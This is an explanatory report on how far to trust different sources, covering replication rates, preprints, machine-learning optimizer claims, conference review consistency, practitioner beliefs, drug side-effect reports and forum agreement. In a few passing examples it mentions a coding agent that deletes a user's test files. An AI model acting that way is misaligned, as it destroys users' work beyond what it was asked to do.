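Depending on the 33 unpublished trials in Bai and colleagues' sample, the share of changed conclusions could be anywhere from 1.3% to 23%. The lower figure applies if review would have overturned none of those trials' conclusions, and the higher one (35 out of 152) applies if it would have overturned all of them.

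A similar calculation shows how much less a reader should trust a paper because it is a preprint. Assume that journal articles in some field replicate 50% of the time, that 22% of preprints never reach a journal, and that those replicate half as often as journal articles. An average preprint would then replicate about 45% of the time, or 39% if the unpublished ones never replicated at all. Under these assumptions, a reader should probably lower their estimate for a preprint by around 5 percentage points, and by at most about 11. Good forecasters can find larger differences than that between individual papers.

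The median clinical preprint took about six months to appear in a journal, so a three-month-old preprint's absence from journals is not evidence against it. If it still hasn't appeared after two years, that is mild evidence against the study, especially if the study is small.

### Published gains in machine learning

Nobody has replicated a random sample of machine-learning papers, so the field has no figure like SCORE's. One obstacle is that journals give little reward for replication. The New York Times reports that when Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated an AI study and could not match the original results, a journal rejected her paper for lack of novelty. Researchers have, however, re-evaluated groups of published methods under equal conditions.

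The clearest cases concern optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. The standard one is AdamW, and papers proposing a new optimizer often report that the new one trains a language model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten others. It searched separately for good settings for each optimizer, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

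With AdamW properly tuned, no other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast. The advantage also shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested and still small for a language model. Earlier papers reported larger speedups mainly because they compared against a poorly tuned AdamW. Several used settings from an old recipe, and correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, which could account for all of a claimed doubling.

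In *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025), Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues tuned three optimizers separately and got roughly similar results from them. Sophia, whose creators had claimed a twofold speed-up, fitted the training text best, but the models trained with AdamW did best on practical tests. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), some newer methods were consistently worse than AdamW, while others beat it for some lengths of training.

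The re-evaluations don't fully agree with each other either. Wen and colleagues found an optimizer called Muon faster than one called Mars, and the benchmarking study ranked them the other way round. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to how much text the models processed between adjustments, which depended on each team's hardware. Both rankings may be right for their own set-up, so a model that cites either one should say which set-up it came from.

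Chance is a second source of inflated gains. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested methods for improving mathematical reasoning in small models. Many papers in this area rely on AIME 2024, a school competition with 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. The team ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Across their tests, scores typically varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. Moving the same model to a different computer cluster shifted its score by up to 8 points.

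A re-evaluation examined a group of 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for correct answers. All their reported improvements fell within the range of scores the original model could get by chance. Gains from training on worked solutions held up better, including on newer problems.

Some authors catch the problem in their own work. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes models trained to reason in Greek. When the researchers trained one set-up three times with different seeds, accuracy varied enough to overturn five conclusions they had already written down. The share of the reasoning in Greek stayed the same, and the length of the reasoning barely changed. A claim about how a model behaves may therefore deserve more trust than a claim that one version is a few points more accurate, even in the same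 paper.

These studies probably overstate how often machine-learning results fail, because researchers tend to re-test claims they already doubt. They also concern small models, whose training a university can afford to repeat.

### Two committees, one paper

Whether a leading conference accepts a machine-learning paper depends partly on which committee reviews it, so acceptance is an imperfect way to identify the sounder papers. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, tested the consistency of its decisions in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. In 2021 the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees choosing that share at random would disagree on about 38%. In both years, roughly half of the accepted papers would have been different if the organisers had run the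 process again.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later found that reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among the accepted papers and some correlation among the rejected ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This evidence is indirect, because citations measure influence rather than truth. Still, it suggests that a rejected preprint and an accepted paper of middling quality are often hard to tell apart, and that a model should give conference acceptance only a little extra weight.

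### A starting confidence for one source

The table gives a prior, based on this evidence, for a single positive claim from each type of source. The social science figures are close to measured rates. The machine learning figures are judgements because there is no random sample, and another reader of the same studies could reasonably set them 10 or 15 points higher or lower.

| Claim | Peer-reviewed paper | Preprint |
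|---|---|---|
| Social science: the effect would appear again, in the same direction | 50–55% | 45–55% |
| Social science: the effect is about as large as reported | About 30% | 25–30% |
| Laboratory cancer biology: the result would appear again | 40–50% | 35–45% |
| Machine learning: a new method beats a well-tuned rival by the stated margin | 20–30% | 20–30% |
| Machine learning: the new method gives some gain in a similar set-up | 50–60% | 45–60% |
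| Machine learning: a named model scored about this much on a large test, under stated conditions | 85–90% | 80–90% |

Clinical trials are omitted here because comparing preprints with journal articles does not show how often either is right. The evidence does support giving a preprint of a large trial with a low risk of bias nearly as much confidence as the journal article that will probably follow, and giving a preprint of a small trial with obvious weaknesses clearly less.

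Whether a finding holds up depends more on the type of claim than on peer review. In machine learning, claims like "this model scored 70%" and "this method is twice as fast" differ by about 60 percentage points in how often they hold up, while peer-reviewed papers and preprints differ by at most 5. All the figures concern whether a finding was right at the time, and they are lower still for questions about the present because the literature lags.

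A few details about a result should quickly shift the estimate away from the table's machine-learning figures. A three-point gain on a 30-problem test from a single run is weaker evidence than those figures reflect. The same gain is considerably stronger evidence if it is averaged over ten or more seeds and measured against a baseline that the authors tuned as carefully as their own method. The strongest evidence is a second team getting the same result on its own hardware, whether or not a journal has published either report.

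## How often are practitioners right about their own field?

Practitioners know their field by doing the work, and sociologists treat this as a distinct kind of knowledge. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do an activity, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it fluently without being able to do it.

Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Rain had left radioactive caesium on the hills where their sheep grazed, and the government restricted sales of the animals. When scientists penned sheep on small plots to test a way of reducing the contamination, the farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would do badly in a pen. The scientists later abandoned the trial. The farmers were authorities on their sheep, though they had no training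 in radiation. Similarly, a programmer can know that an AI tool keeps deleting test files without having any special knowledge of why it does so.

Someone who follows a field closely can sound like a person who works in it. This is called interactional expertise, and it can mislead a language model that reads forums. Fluent jargon is therefore weak evidence that a post is first-hand. Details that someone would learn only by doing the work, such as an error message or the number of reports received last month, are better evidence.

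*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts to believe. It suggests comparing their arguments, the agreement of other experts, formal credentials, signs of bias and past record. Critics object that a novice would need expertise to apply these tests properly. Past record suits a language model best, since a model can look up how earlier claims turned out even if it can't judge the arguments. But few bloggers have made enough checkable claims to score each blogger individually, and nobody has checked a random sample of practitioner posts. The closest substitutes are studies of what programmers believe and follow-ups of doctors' reports of drug side effects.

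### What programmers believe and what their projects show

Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird (2016), in *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*, asked about 2,500 people at Microsoft to rate 16 claims about software quality, and 564 replied. When asked where their strongest opinions came from, respondents picked personal experience 1,033 times and research papers 257 times.

Some of these opinions agreed with the research. The respondents agreed most strongly that code reviews reduce defects, which decades of studies support. They were least convinced that fixing a defect is riskier than adding a feature, although earlier research gives fairly strong evidence that fixes are risky. They were almost as sure that coding standards help as they were about reviews, but Devanbu and colleagues could find only one published test of a standard, and it offered little evidence of a benefit.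 The practitioners may be right about standards, and researchers may not have studied them enough to show it.

The survey also found a disagreement that the company's own records could help settle. Developers on an operating system tended to think that teams spread over several locations write worse code, while developers on a web service tended to think that location makes no difference. Each project had around 8,000 developers in more than 100 buildings, so both groups had plenty of relevant experience. Devanbu and colleagues compared the number of bug fixes in files written by developers who worked close together with the number in files written by developers who were spread out. Distance had a tiny effect in both projects once they allowed for a file's size, number of changes, number of developers and main owner. Files written mostly in one building had very slightly fewer fixes, and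 files written mostly in one country had very slightly more.

The operating-system developers may still have noticed a real pattern. An earlier Microsoft study found 15% more defects in components written by people in several buildings, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for the number of developers. The people who blamed distance may therefore have been wrong only about the cause. However, spreading work over several sites may itself bring in more developers. If so, the adjustment removes part of the harm that distance does, and a manager deciding whether to split a team would be wrong to ignore the warning.

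### Popular beliefs and strong effects

If practitioners are good judges of what matters most, their most widely held beliefs should have the strongest support in project data. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* (Shrikanth and Menzies, 2020) tested this with ten beliefs from a survey of 395 practitioners. For each release of 37 open-source projects, the study correlated a property of the files, such as how many people had edited them, with the number of bug fixes those files needed in the next six months.

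The most popular belief, held by 76%, was that files with a complicated history of changes tend to be buggy. Its median correlation was 0.46. 57% believed that large changes bring more bugs, and that belief's correlation was 0.71. Only 30% believed that files are buggier when their main author wrote a smaller part of them, and that belief's correlation was 0.63. Across all ten beliefs, the rank correlation between popularity and empirical support was about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few beliefs.

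All ten medians were positive, between 0.43 and 0.71, so the practitioners had the direction right each time. The survey asked whether they agreed with each belief, not how strong they thought the effect was, so popularity is only a rough guide to the strength they expected. But Shrikanth and Menzies left out correlations that could easily have been due to chance. This makes the support look stronger than it was, especially in small releases, where only strong correlations would be kept.

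Support for the beliefs also varied between projects and over time. Only 24% of projects showed even weak support for all ten beliefs. The pattern involving the main author weakened over time in 51% of projects and strengthened in 2%. A developer could therefore have learned a correct lesson on one project and then applied it to another where it was wrong, or kept believing it after it had stopped being true. Shrikanth and Menzies suggest that this explains much of the mismatch between what developers believe and what their current data show.

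The researchers' tests are imperfect too. *Assessing Developer Beliefs* (Shrikanth and Menzies, 2019), an earlier study, used 46 projects, many of which were also in the later study, but measured each file's whole history instead of one release at a time. It found weak support for the main-author belief, which the later study strongly supported. The earlier study also required a correlation above 0.7 to count a belief as supported, while the later one accepted anything from 0.4. Only one of the ten beliefs in the later study would have passed the stricter standard. When a model retrieves a paper that claims to refute a common belief, it should check how the paper measured the belief and what result would have counted as support.

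A third test, reported in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2021), examined five long-established ideas about programming using 5,424 tasks that 1,356 developers completed on a training course between 1995 and 2006. The data supported only one, that attention to quality makes developers more productive. There was no clear support for the claims that object-oriented programming (a way of organising code into reusable parts) reduces errors, that individual performance varies considerably, that 5,000 hours turn a novice into an expert, or that productivity and reliability depend on a program's length and not its language.

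This result is weaker evidence against practitioners than it looks. The five ideas came from a textbook, and some of them date from the 1960s, so they are closer to received wisdom than to first-hand reports. The tasks were exercises that most people could finish in an afternoon, typically 100 to 200 lines long, and the instructors told the developers not to use library code, so the advantages of reusable parts would hardly show. But years of experience predicted neither faster work nor fewer defects, so a post that opens with "in my twenty years as a developer" may not deserve much extra trust for that.

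Studies like these tend to concentrate on contested beliefs, and practitioners and researchers agree more often than the examples suggest. *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice* (Vogelsang, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2020) reports that 109 practitioners were shown 21 statements from research papers and accepted most of them, though their answers to some depended heavily on their work setting. Both groups could still be wrong, but a model will often find that practitioner testimony and the formal literature support the same conclusion.

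### First reports of drug side effects

Medicine has the longest record of whether individual practitioners' claims turned out to be right. A doctor who suspects that a new drug has harmed a patient often publishes a short case report, and researchers can check years later whether anyone confirmed it. Journal editors review these reports, so they are checked more than a blog post, but their evidence is usually one doctor's account of a few patients.

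*Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) covers the first reports of suspected reactions that appeared in four leading medical journals in 1963. Of the 52 reports, 47 were essentially anecdotes. Venning judged 28 of these convincing as they stood. The other 19 needed confirmation, and researchers had confirmed seven by the early 1980s.

Counting the 28 convincing reports and the seven confirmed later, 35 of the 47 were correct, or 74%. But Venning accepted most of the 28 on their internal evidence, so the 74% depends on one expert's judgement. Of the 19 uncertain reports, seven (37%) were confirmed, and with so few reports the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 59%.

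Venning's criteria are useful because a reader can apply them on the day a report appears. A report was convincing if the reaction came immediately, if it appeared where the patient received the drug, or if the drug was already known to cause it in another form. A report was also convincing if the drug's known chemistry predicted the reaction, or if a very rare event had happened several times. Venning regarded rechallenge as the most satisfactory evidence. In a rechallenge, the patient takes the drug again, by accident or design, and the doctor sees whether the reaction returns.

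More recent follow-ups found far fewer confirmations. *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Loke, Price and colleagues, 2006) traced 63 suspected reactions that five journals had reported in 1997. By 2003, nobody had evaluated 52 of them in any detail, and controlled studies supported just three. Some warnings still reached doctors through standard references. Of the 48 drugs listed in these references, 15 had the suspected reaction added to one reference and seven to another, although only one reaction in each group had been confirmed.

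The lowest rate comes from Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*. They looked for follow-up studies of 56 newly suspected reactions to 24 drugs and found none that confirmed a reaction. One study contradicted a suspected link between certain antiviral drugs and miscarriage, finding no link between the drugs and adverse birth outcomes.

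Researchers produced those 56 warnings by searching large databases for reactions that appear more often in reports about one drug than in reports about others, not by asking doctors about their own patients. The data are free and an online calculator makes each comparison in seconds, so researchers can easily run hundreds and publish those that look significant. A model can learn something about automated searches for warnings from the result of zero out of 56, but little about how often doctors are right about the patients they treat.

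### Why "never followed up" is not "false"

The 2006 study measured how seldom researchers follow up a warning, and it leaves the accuracy of the warnings almost entirely open. Three of the 63 suspected reactions were confirmed, but 52 were never evaluated. Even if all the other evaluated reactions were false, the share of real ones could be anywhere from 5%, if all 52 unexamined reactions were false, to 87%, if all 52 were real.

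A suspected drug reaction can go unconfirmed for many reasons. In Venning's sample, the manufacturer withdrew one drug because of the suspected reaction, which made later confirmation impossible. Some reactions may be so rare that the next case never reached a journal. Others are too common for case reports to settle. A few women taking the contraceptive pill reported hair loss, but many women lose hair without it, so only a large comparative study could show whether the pill was the cause. Even a serious suspicion can take a long time to confirm. A 1963 report linked the pill to heart attacks, but the first verification took seven years and general acceptance took 13.

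The less likely anyone was to check a claim, the less a lack of follow-up counts against it. Suppose that real reactions get no follow-up 80% of the time and false alarms get none 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio of finding no follow-up is then 80/90, or 0.89, which would lower a 50% probability that a reaction is real only to 47%.

Silence is stronger evidence against a claim when many people would have noticed if the claim were true. Venning took the lack of later reports as support for treating a suspected link between the antibiotic nitrofurantoin and a type of anaemia as a false alarm. Similarly, if a blogger reports that a popular tool corrupts files whenever a certain setting is on, and thousands of users say nothing about it for a year, the report was probably wrong or limited to one machine. A year of silence would be very weak evidence against a claim that the tool makes code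 slightly harder to maintain.

Follow-up also happens outside published research. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) tracked 603 possible drug risks that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found in its own database of reports. The agency had resolved 413 of them by the end of 2021 and took action on 78% of those, mostly by changing the drug's label. Yet where published studies existed, they supported the agency's decision for only 17 of 57 risks. A label change can be a precaution, so the 78% does not measure how many risks were real. But regulators may have unpublished evidence, and a model that relied on journals alone would treat many of these warnings as unsupported.

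### Practitioners ahead of the papers in machine learning

Machine learning has no equivalent of these follow-ups, so the evidence consists of individual cases. In the clearest one, the maintainers of curl and Linux noticed that security reports written with AI had improved months before this appeared in the literature, and later data from other projects also suggested an improvement. But a maintainer could not tell from their own inbox how far the improvement extended, and Google's reviewers were still complaining of invalid reports in October.

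In the second case, practitioners did better by ignoring the papers. AdamW remained the standard optimizer while a series of papers reported rivals up to twice as fast. Wen and colleagues later found that the largest of these gains came mainly from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Practitioners may have kept AdamW out of habit, or because a failed training run costs a lot of money, so their choice is weaker evidence than an explicit report would be. Still, they had a strong financial interest in faster training, so the fact that they hadn't switched was a good reason to doubt the claims of a twofold speedup.

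Practitioners' tips have also failed when tested. The context files that many programmers write for coding agents brought no detectable gain in correct solutions. Other advice stops working when the models change. For example, putting worked examples in a coding prompt stopped working for some of OpenAI's models.

### The tips people remember

Well-known cases in which practitioners were right are weak evidence of how often they are right, because people retell the successes and forget the rest. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced the discovery of 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdote. This is a good reason for a regulator to read anecdotes, but it doesn't show that most anecdotes are correct, because Venning started from reactions that had turned out to be real. The review of reports from 1963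 is a fairer test because it began with every first report in four journals, including those that were never confirmed.

Practitioners' tips can seem much more reliable than they are when people mention the successful ones more often. Suppose practitioners post 1,000 tips, of which 50 work. If people mention each successful tip 20 times and each failed one once, there will be 1,000 mentions of tips that work and 950 of tips that don't. A reader who counted mentions would conclude that about half of all tips work, when only 5% do.

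Language models are especially prone to this problem when they answer from memory, because they learn more strongly what many documents repeat. The distortion can also make practitioners look wrong more often than they are. A spectacular failure gets retold as a joke, while a tip that works so well that software makers build it into their products may stop appearing in posts. In either case, the remedy is to start from claims that somebody recorded before the outcome was known.

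### Whether, how much and why

Practitioners seem to be most reliable on whether something happens, less reliable on how large it is, and least reliable on why it happens. The evidence supports the first part fairly well. Venning questioned whether drugs had caused the patients' reactions, but did not dispute that the patients had them. The ten beliefs about buggy files were all correct, on average, about the direction of the effect. The maintainers who said that AI-written reports were improving were right that something had changed.

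There is less evidence on how well practitioners judge the size of an effect, but it fairly consistently suggests that they judge it poorly. More popular beliefs about buggy files did not clearly correspond to stronger effects, and programmers have misjudged how much AI tools changed even their own speed. One person's experience rarely includes all the cases needed to calculate a rate. A doctor sees the patients who fall ill after taking a drug, but not the thousands elsewhere who take it without trouble.

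Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, draw a similar line. They describe four kinds of side effect that a single well-documented case can establish:

- Chemical tests show that the damaged tissue or a kidney stone consists mainly of the drug itself.
- The place or pattern of the injury could hardly have another explanation, as with a mouth ulcer where an aspirin tablet rested.
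- A physical test reproduces the reaction, such as a skin test for a drug that causes an allergy to light.
- The patient has an infection, and the organism matches one in the product.

Even in these cases, they note, researchers need separate data to find out how often the harm occurs.

These four kinds also count against the claim that practitioners are least reliable on causes. Each is a claim about cause that one doctor can get right from one patient. Practitioners often go wrong when they infer a cause from a pattern with several possible explanations, such as the belief that distance between teams produces defects. No study has compared their judgements of size and of cause on the same claims, so there is no firm basis for calling either less reliable.

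Practitioners are more likely to be right when they could see the relevant comparison. A programmer who turns a setting off, sees an error disappear, and sees it return when the setting goes back on has done something close to a rechallenge, in which a doctor restarts a drug to see whether a side effect returns. We can trust that programmer about what triggers the error, but not necessarily about how the software produces it. A programmer who says that a model "got worse after the update" has usually compared today's tasks with a memory of different tasks, so the update is not the only thing that changed.

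The table gives starting figures for whether a single claim by an identifiable practitioner with no obvious interest in the answer was right when they made it. Only the figure for untested causes is based on a measured rate, Venning's seven out of 19. The rest are judgements, and the figure for size is the least certain.

| Claim | Example | Starting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The author saw an event and describes it in detail | "The agent deleted my test files" | 85–95% |
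| The author removed a suspected trigger and then restored it | "The error returns when I switch caching on" | 75–90% |
| Two things tend to go together in the author's field | "Large changes bring more bugs" | 55–75% |
| One thing caused another, with no comparison | "The update made the model worse at maths" | 25–50% |
| An effect has about the stated size, without measurement | "This tool makes me 40% faster" | 15–35% |

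The example about large changes also shows that the support for a claim depends on how it is worded. The project data strongly support the claim that large changes and bugs occur together, but advice to split every large change into small ones assumes that size causes the bugs. That assumption belongs with the other untested causes until somebody tries the advice and compares the results.

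## How much is agreement on a forum worth?

A single practitioner can easily be wrong about how large an effect is or what caused it, but many practitioners who agree might seem more trustworthy. The mathematical case for trusting crowds goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and members err independently of one another, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

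Adding independent advisers quickly makes their majority more accurate. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies the theorem to people who put one question to several AI systems, but the arithmetic is the same for forum members. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time.

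That figure applies before anyone sees the votes. If the vote is 8 to 6, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time. When voters are equally good and independent, opposing votes cancel, so a vote of 8 to 6, or even 100 to 98, is worth the same as two people agreeing with nobody opposed.

### When members share their errors

Forum members usually read the earlier replies before they write their own. If 13 of the 14 advisers copied the first, the majority would be right 70% of the time, as often as the first adviser alone.

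People who never read each other can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but does not make their errors independent, because they may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty method. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) similarly notes that people who follow the same news and websites may agree more without being more accurate, because some of what they agree on is wrong.

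A larger crowd can't fix this. Suppose three quarters of a field's questions are straightforward, and each member gets 80% of those right. The available evidence on the other quarter is misleading, and each member gets only 40% of those right. Each member is then right 70% of the time overall. The majority of a huge crowd would be right on nearly all the straightforward questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so it would be right 75% of the time, only five points better than one member.

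Unanimity is also less reassuring than it looks when advisers' judgements are correlated. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. When Sasahara and colleagues simulated advisers whose underlying judgements had a correlation of 0.5, all 14 were wrong about once in 66. All 14 were right about one time in five, so a unanimous verdict was correct about 93% of the time, roughly the same as when three independent advisers agree.

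### Counting the independent sources

The effective number of independent sources is how many truly separate witnesses a set of correlated reports is worth. For n reports whose errors have an average correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, it is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from averaging measurements. Variance measures how widely a measurement scatters around the truth. Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance by n. If the errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1) × r) times as large. The effective number is the number of independent measurements that would give an equally precise average.

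Ten posts with r = 0.5 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent posts. A hundred such posts are worth 1.98, and the total can never exceed 1/r, which is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit for experts who state probabilities.

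If one post has a likelihood ratio of 3, ten independent posts would multiply the odds by 59,049, while ten posts that together provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent posts would multiply them by about 7.

The formula is only approximate for forums, where most posts assert or deny something instead of measuring it. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) notes that averages and majority votes respond differently to group size. The simulated panel of 14 gives a rough check. A correlation of 0.5 between the advisers' underlying judgements produces a correlation of about 0.32 between their verdicts. The formula then gives 2.7 independent advisers, close to the three that matched the panel's unanimous verdict.

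Nobody knows r for a given thread, so a reader has to estimate it from how the posts came about. A reader can also easily mistake independent agreement for correlated error. For example, ten people who report that a website is down may agree because it is down, and each may have checked separately.

### A forum's record can expire

A reader who can't estimate r might look at how often a forum's advice has been right. This is easiest with stock tips, because later prices show whether each tip was right. Wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum where mostly amateur investors discuss risky trades, became famous in January 2021 when its members bought heavily into GameStop, a video-game retailer. Professional investors had bet that the shares would fall, and many had to buy shares to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. The price rose from $17.35 on 5 January to a peak of $483 on 28 January.

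*Place Your Bets?* (Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues, 2024) studied the forum's "due diligence" posts, which analyse a company and recommend buying or selling its shares. Before this short squeeze, the recommendations predicted both later returns and news about companies' cash flows. Afterwards, they no longer predicted returns. An earlier version of the study, summarised by the investment site Alpha Architect, covered 5,015 such posts from July 2018 to June 2021. In that version, each additional buy recommendation before the squeeze was associated with a return about 5.2 percentage points higher over the next month, or 2.3 points higher when GameStop and the cinema chain AMC were excluded.

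The forum had grown from 500,000 users in July 2018 to 10.7 million by June 2021. According to Alpha Architect, the share of posts that relied on coordinated buying to push up a price rose by 165%, and the share about attention-grabbing stocks rose by 75%. Bradley and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy was concentrated in these posts. A reader who judged each post by its reasoning, rather than trusting the forum's record, might therefore have avoided some of the decline.

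The researchers' own conclusion went out of date in the same way. In the working paper *Place your bets?*, Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues (2021) had concluded that "both WSB posters and users are skilled". By the time the paper came out, the squeeze had already begun to draw in new members.

Other researchers dispute whether the forum was ever skilled. In *Is there good investment advice on r/wallstreetbets?*, Wildi (2024) checked 3,650 due diligence posts by hand and found that before 2021 they had no general link with later returns. Wildi suggests that the earlier result may have been a false positive because it was only modestly significant, though the two studies also used different samples and statistical models. Both studies found that share prices tended to move against the forum's recommendations in 2021, but Wildi found this only after excluding GameStop and three other stocks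 that the forum had made famous.

There is also evidence in the forum's favour. *Democratization of Retail Trading* (Buz and de Melo, 2023) compared the forum's recommendations on large American companies with more than 16,000 from investment banks, and found that the forum's average returns were competitive with those of the best banks. Wildi had doubts about an earlier study by the same pair, which chose the forum's most popular stocks from 2018 to 2021 and measured their returns over the same years. Members may talk most about stocks that have already done well. Wildi found that members' opinions of a stock usually followed large price changes and did not predict the next ones.

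The main exceptions were stocks such as GameStop, where members' own buying moved the price. Their shared prediction came true partly because they acted on it, so its success is weak evidence of how well they judge companies.

A track record describes the people who were posting at the time, so it may no longer apply once the membership, the topics or the rewards for posting change. More than 60% of the posts Wildi collected came from 2021, although that year made up only about 5% of the period covered. A language model trained on such an archive would learn mostly from the newer posters, while a favourable study of the years up to 2020 would describe the older ones. Neither the archive nor the study would show how good the advice is in December 2026, because the study would stop at 2020 and Wildi's data end in June 2021.

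### Forum answers go stale too

A forum can respond to news within hours, but its old answers stay online for years. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected 52,177 answers that commenters on this question-and-answer site for programmers had described as obsolete, deprecated or outdated. Commenters had flagged 58.4% of these within 24 hours of posting, so more than half were probably obsolete from the start.

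The 58.4% applies only to flagged answers, and few answers had been flagged. Even for Node.js, a tool for running programs on web servers and the topic with the highest rate, the share was 0.36%. The figure may also overstate how often obsolete answers were already obsolete when posted. If readers check new answers most carefully, an answer that goes out of date three years later is less likely to be flagged in a comment. In a hand check of 669 flagged answers, a quarter were not obsolete.

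Users repaired few of the obsolete answers. Zhang and colleagues examined 669 answers they had confirmed were obsolete and found that users had updated 20.5% of them and added a new answer in 6.3% of cases. When users did respond, they took 118 days on average. The person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted, and 44.1% of the flagged answers had this mark. The researchers found no case in which the asker had moved it to a newer answer.

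They also ran a check that did not depend on comments. Many of the internet's technical rules appear in numbered documents, and a new document can replace an old one. Of 21,591 answers that mentioned such documents, half referred to one that had since been replaced, and users had updated only 5.7% of those answers. Some of these answers may still be right, because a new document can leave most of the old rules in place. But the result suggests that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an old answer is current.

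About 64% of the obsolete answers in the checked sample still worked, typically for people with an older version of the software. A model should find out which version the user has before it discards an answer. It should also read the comments, which contained an updated solution in 44.8% of cases. A search tool that retrieves only the accepted answer would miss any correction in the comments.

These data end in August 2017, before programmers could ask a chatbot such questions. Someone who gets a working answer from a chatbot leaves no comment for the next reader, so old answers on public forums may now go uncorrected for longer.

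### What patients report

Forums can also contain first-hand reports that never reach official channels. *Descriptions of Adverse Drug Reactions Are Less Informative in Forums* (Karapetiantz, Bellet and colleagues, 2018) compared French patient forums with the national database of suspected side effects, which mostly contains reports from doctors and pharmacists. Experts read 5,149 posts about six drugs and accepted 1,284 (about a quarter) as possible case reports. They rejected duplicates, questions, and second-hand accounts such as "My neighbor told me that".

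Even the accepted posts contained much less detail than the official reports. After adjustment for the number of reports per drug, 10% of posts gave the patient's age, compared with 94% of official reports, and 15% gave the outcome, compared with 85%. Only 24% showed how long after starting the drug the reaction began, compared with 69%. Venning had relied on timing to judge which of doctors' first reports were convincing, so this gap makes the posts much harder to assess. The posts more often stated why the patient was taking the drug, at 58% compared with 38% of official reports.

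Of the forum cases, 4% were serious, compared with 46% of those in the database. But 24% of the forum cases included a reaction that the drug's official description did not list, compared with 17% of the database cases, and 197 of the unexpected reactions in the forum cases were missing from the database. For some drugs, the researchers had selected posts about particular reactions or misuse, which may have affected the share of unexpected reactions. They also did not establish that the drugs had caused all 197.

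A model that ignored forums would miss some of these leads, especially for milder effects that a patient might never mention to a doctor. A model could reasonably tell a user that several patients have described a reaction, but not how common the reaction is or that the drug causes it. Karapetiantz and colleagues recommend forums as a secondary source to complement the official reports.

### Signs that agreement carries information

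Agreement on a forum is worth most when it comes from separate first-hand trials. Ten programmers who each describe their own project, software version and result have probably run ten separate tests, especially if the details differ in ways that someone copying would be unlikely to invent. Agreement among people who used different tools is even stronger evidence, because different tools are less likely to share the same fault.

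Reports of failure also make agreement more credible. Some dissent is normal even when the majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is correct more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers are on each side in about 61% of cases. A long thread without dissent may mean that the question was easy, but it may also mean that members copied one another, that moderators removed the objections, or that people for whom the advice failed left without posting.

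When a member disagrees, a reply that repeats the test under that member's conditions adds evidence, while 50 votes against the member may add very little. The volume of discussion is also an unreliable guide. Wildi found almost no relation between the number of comments on a due diligence post and later share prices. Bradley and colleagues had found that, before 2021, comments added some information when they agreed with the author, but that finding concerns the content of the comments, not their number.

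Posters with something to lose deserve more trust if they would lose it by being wrong. Wallstreetbets expects members to state their trading positions. A member who already owns a stock has money at risk, but gains when readers believe the post and buy, whether or not the analysis is correct. A programmer who recommends a tool to colleagues under a real name has a better incentive, since the colleagues will soon find out whether it works.

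### Signs that it does not

Many posts can come from one source. Common signs are links to the same page, the same unusual figure or mistake, and a burst of similar posts just after a popular one. For example, posts about AI-written reports sent to curl can look like separate evidence even when they all rely on Daniel Stenberg's blog. A model should trace such claims to their original source and count them as one piece of evidence.

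Sellers can manufacture agreement. In a pump-and-dump scheme, promoters talk up a stock they own and sell it to the people they persuade. Anonymity makes this easier because, as Alpha Architect notes, a promoter can switch identities without being held to account. Sellers of software or training courses could use the same tactic. If the praise would appear whether or not the product was good, it isn't evidence of quality, however many accounts post it.

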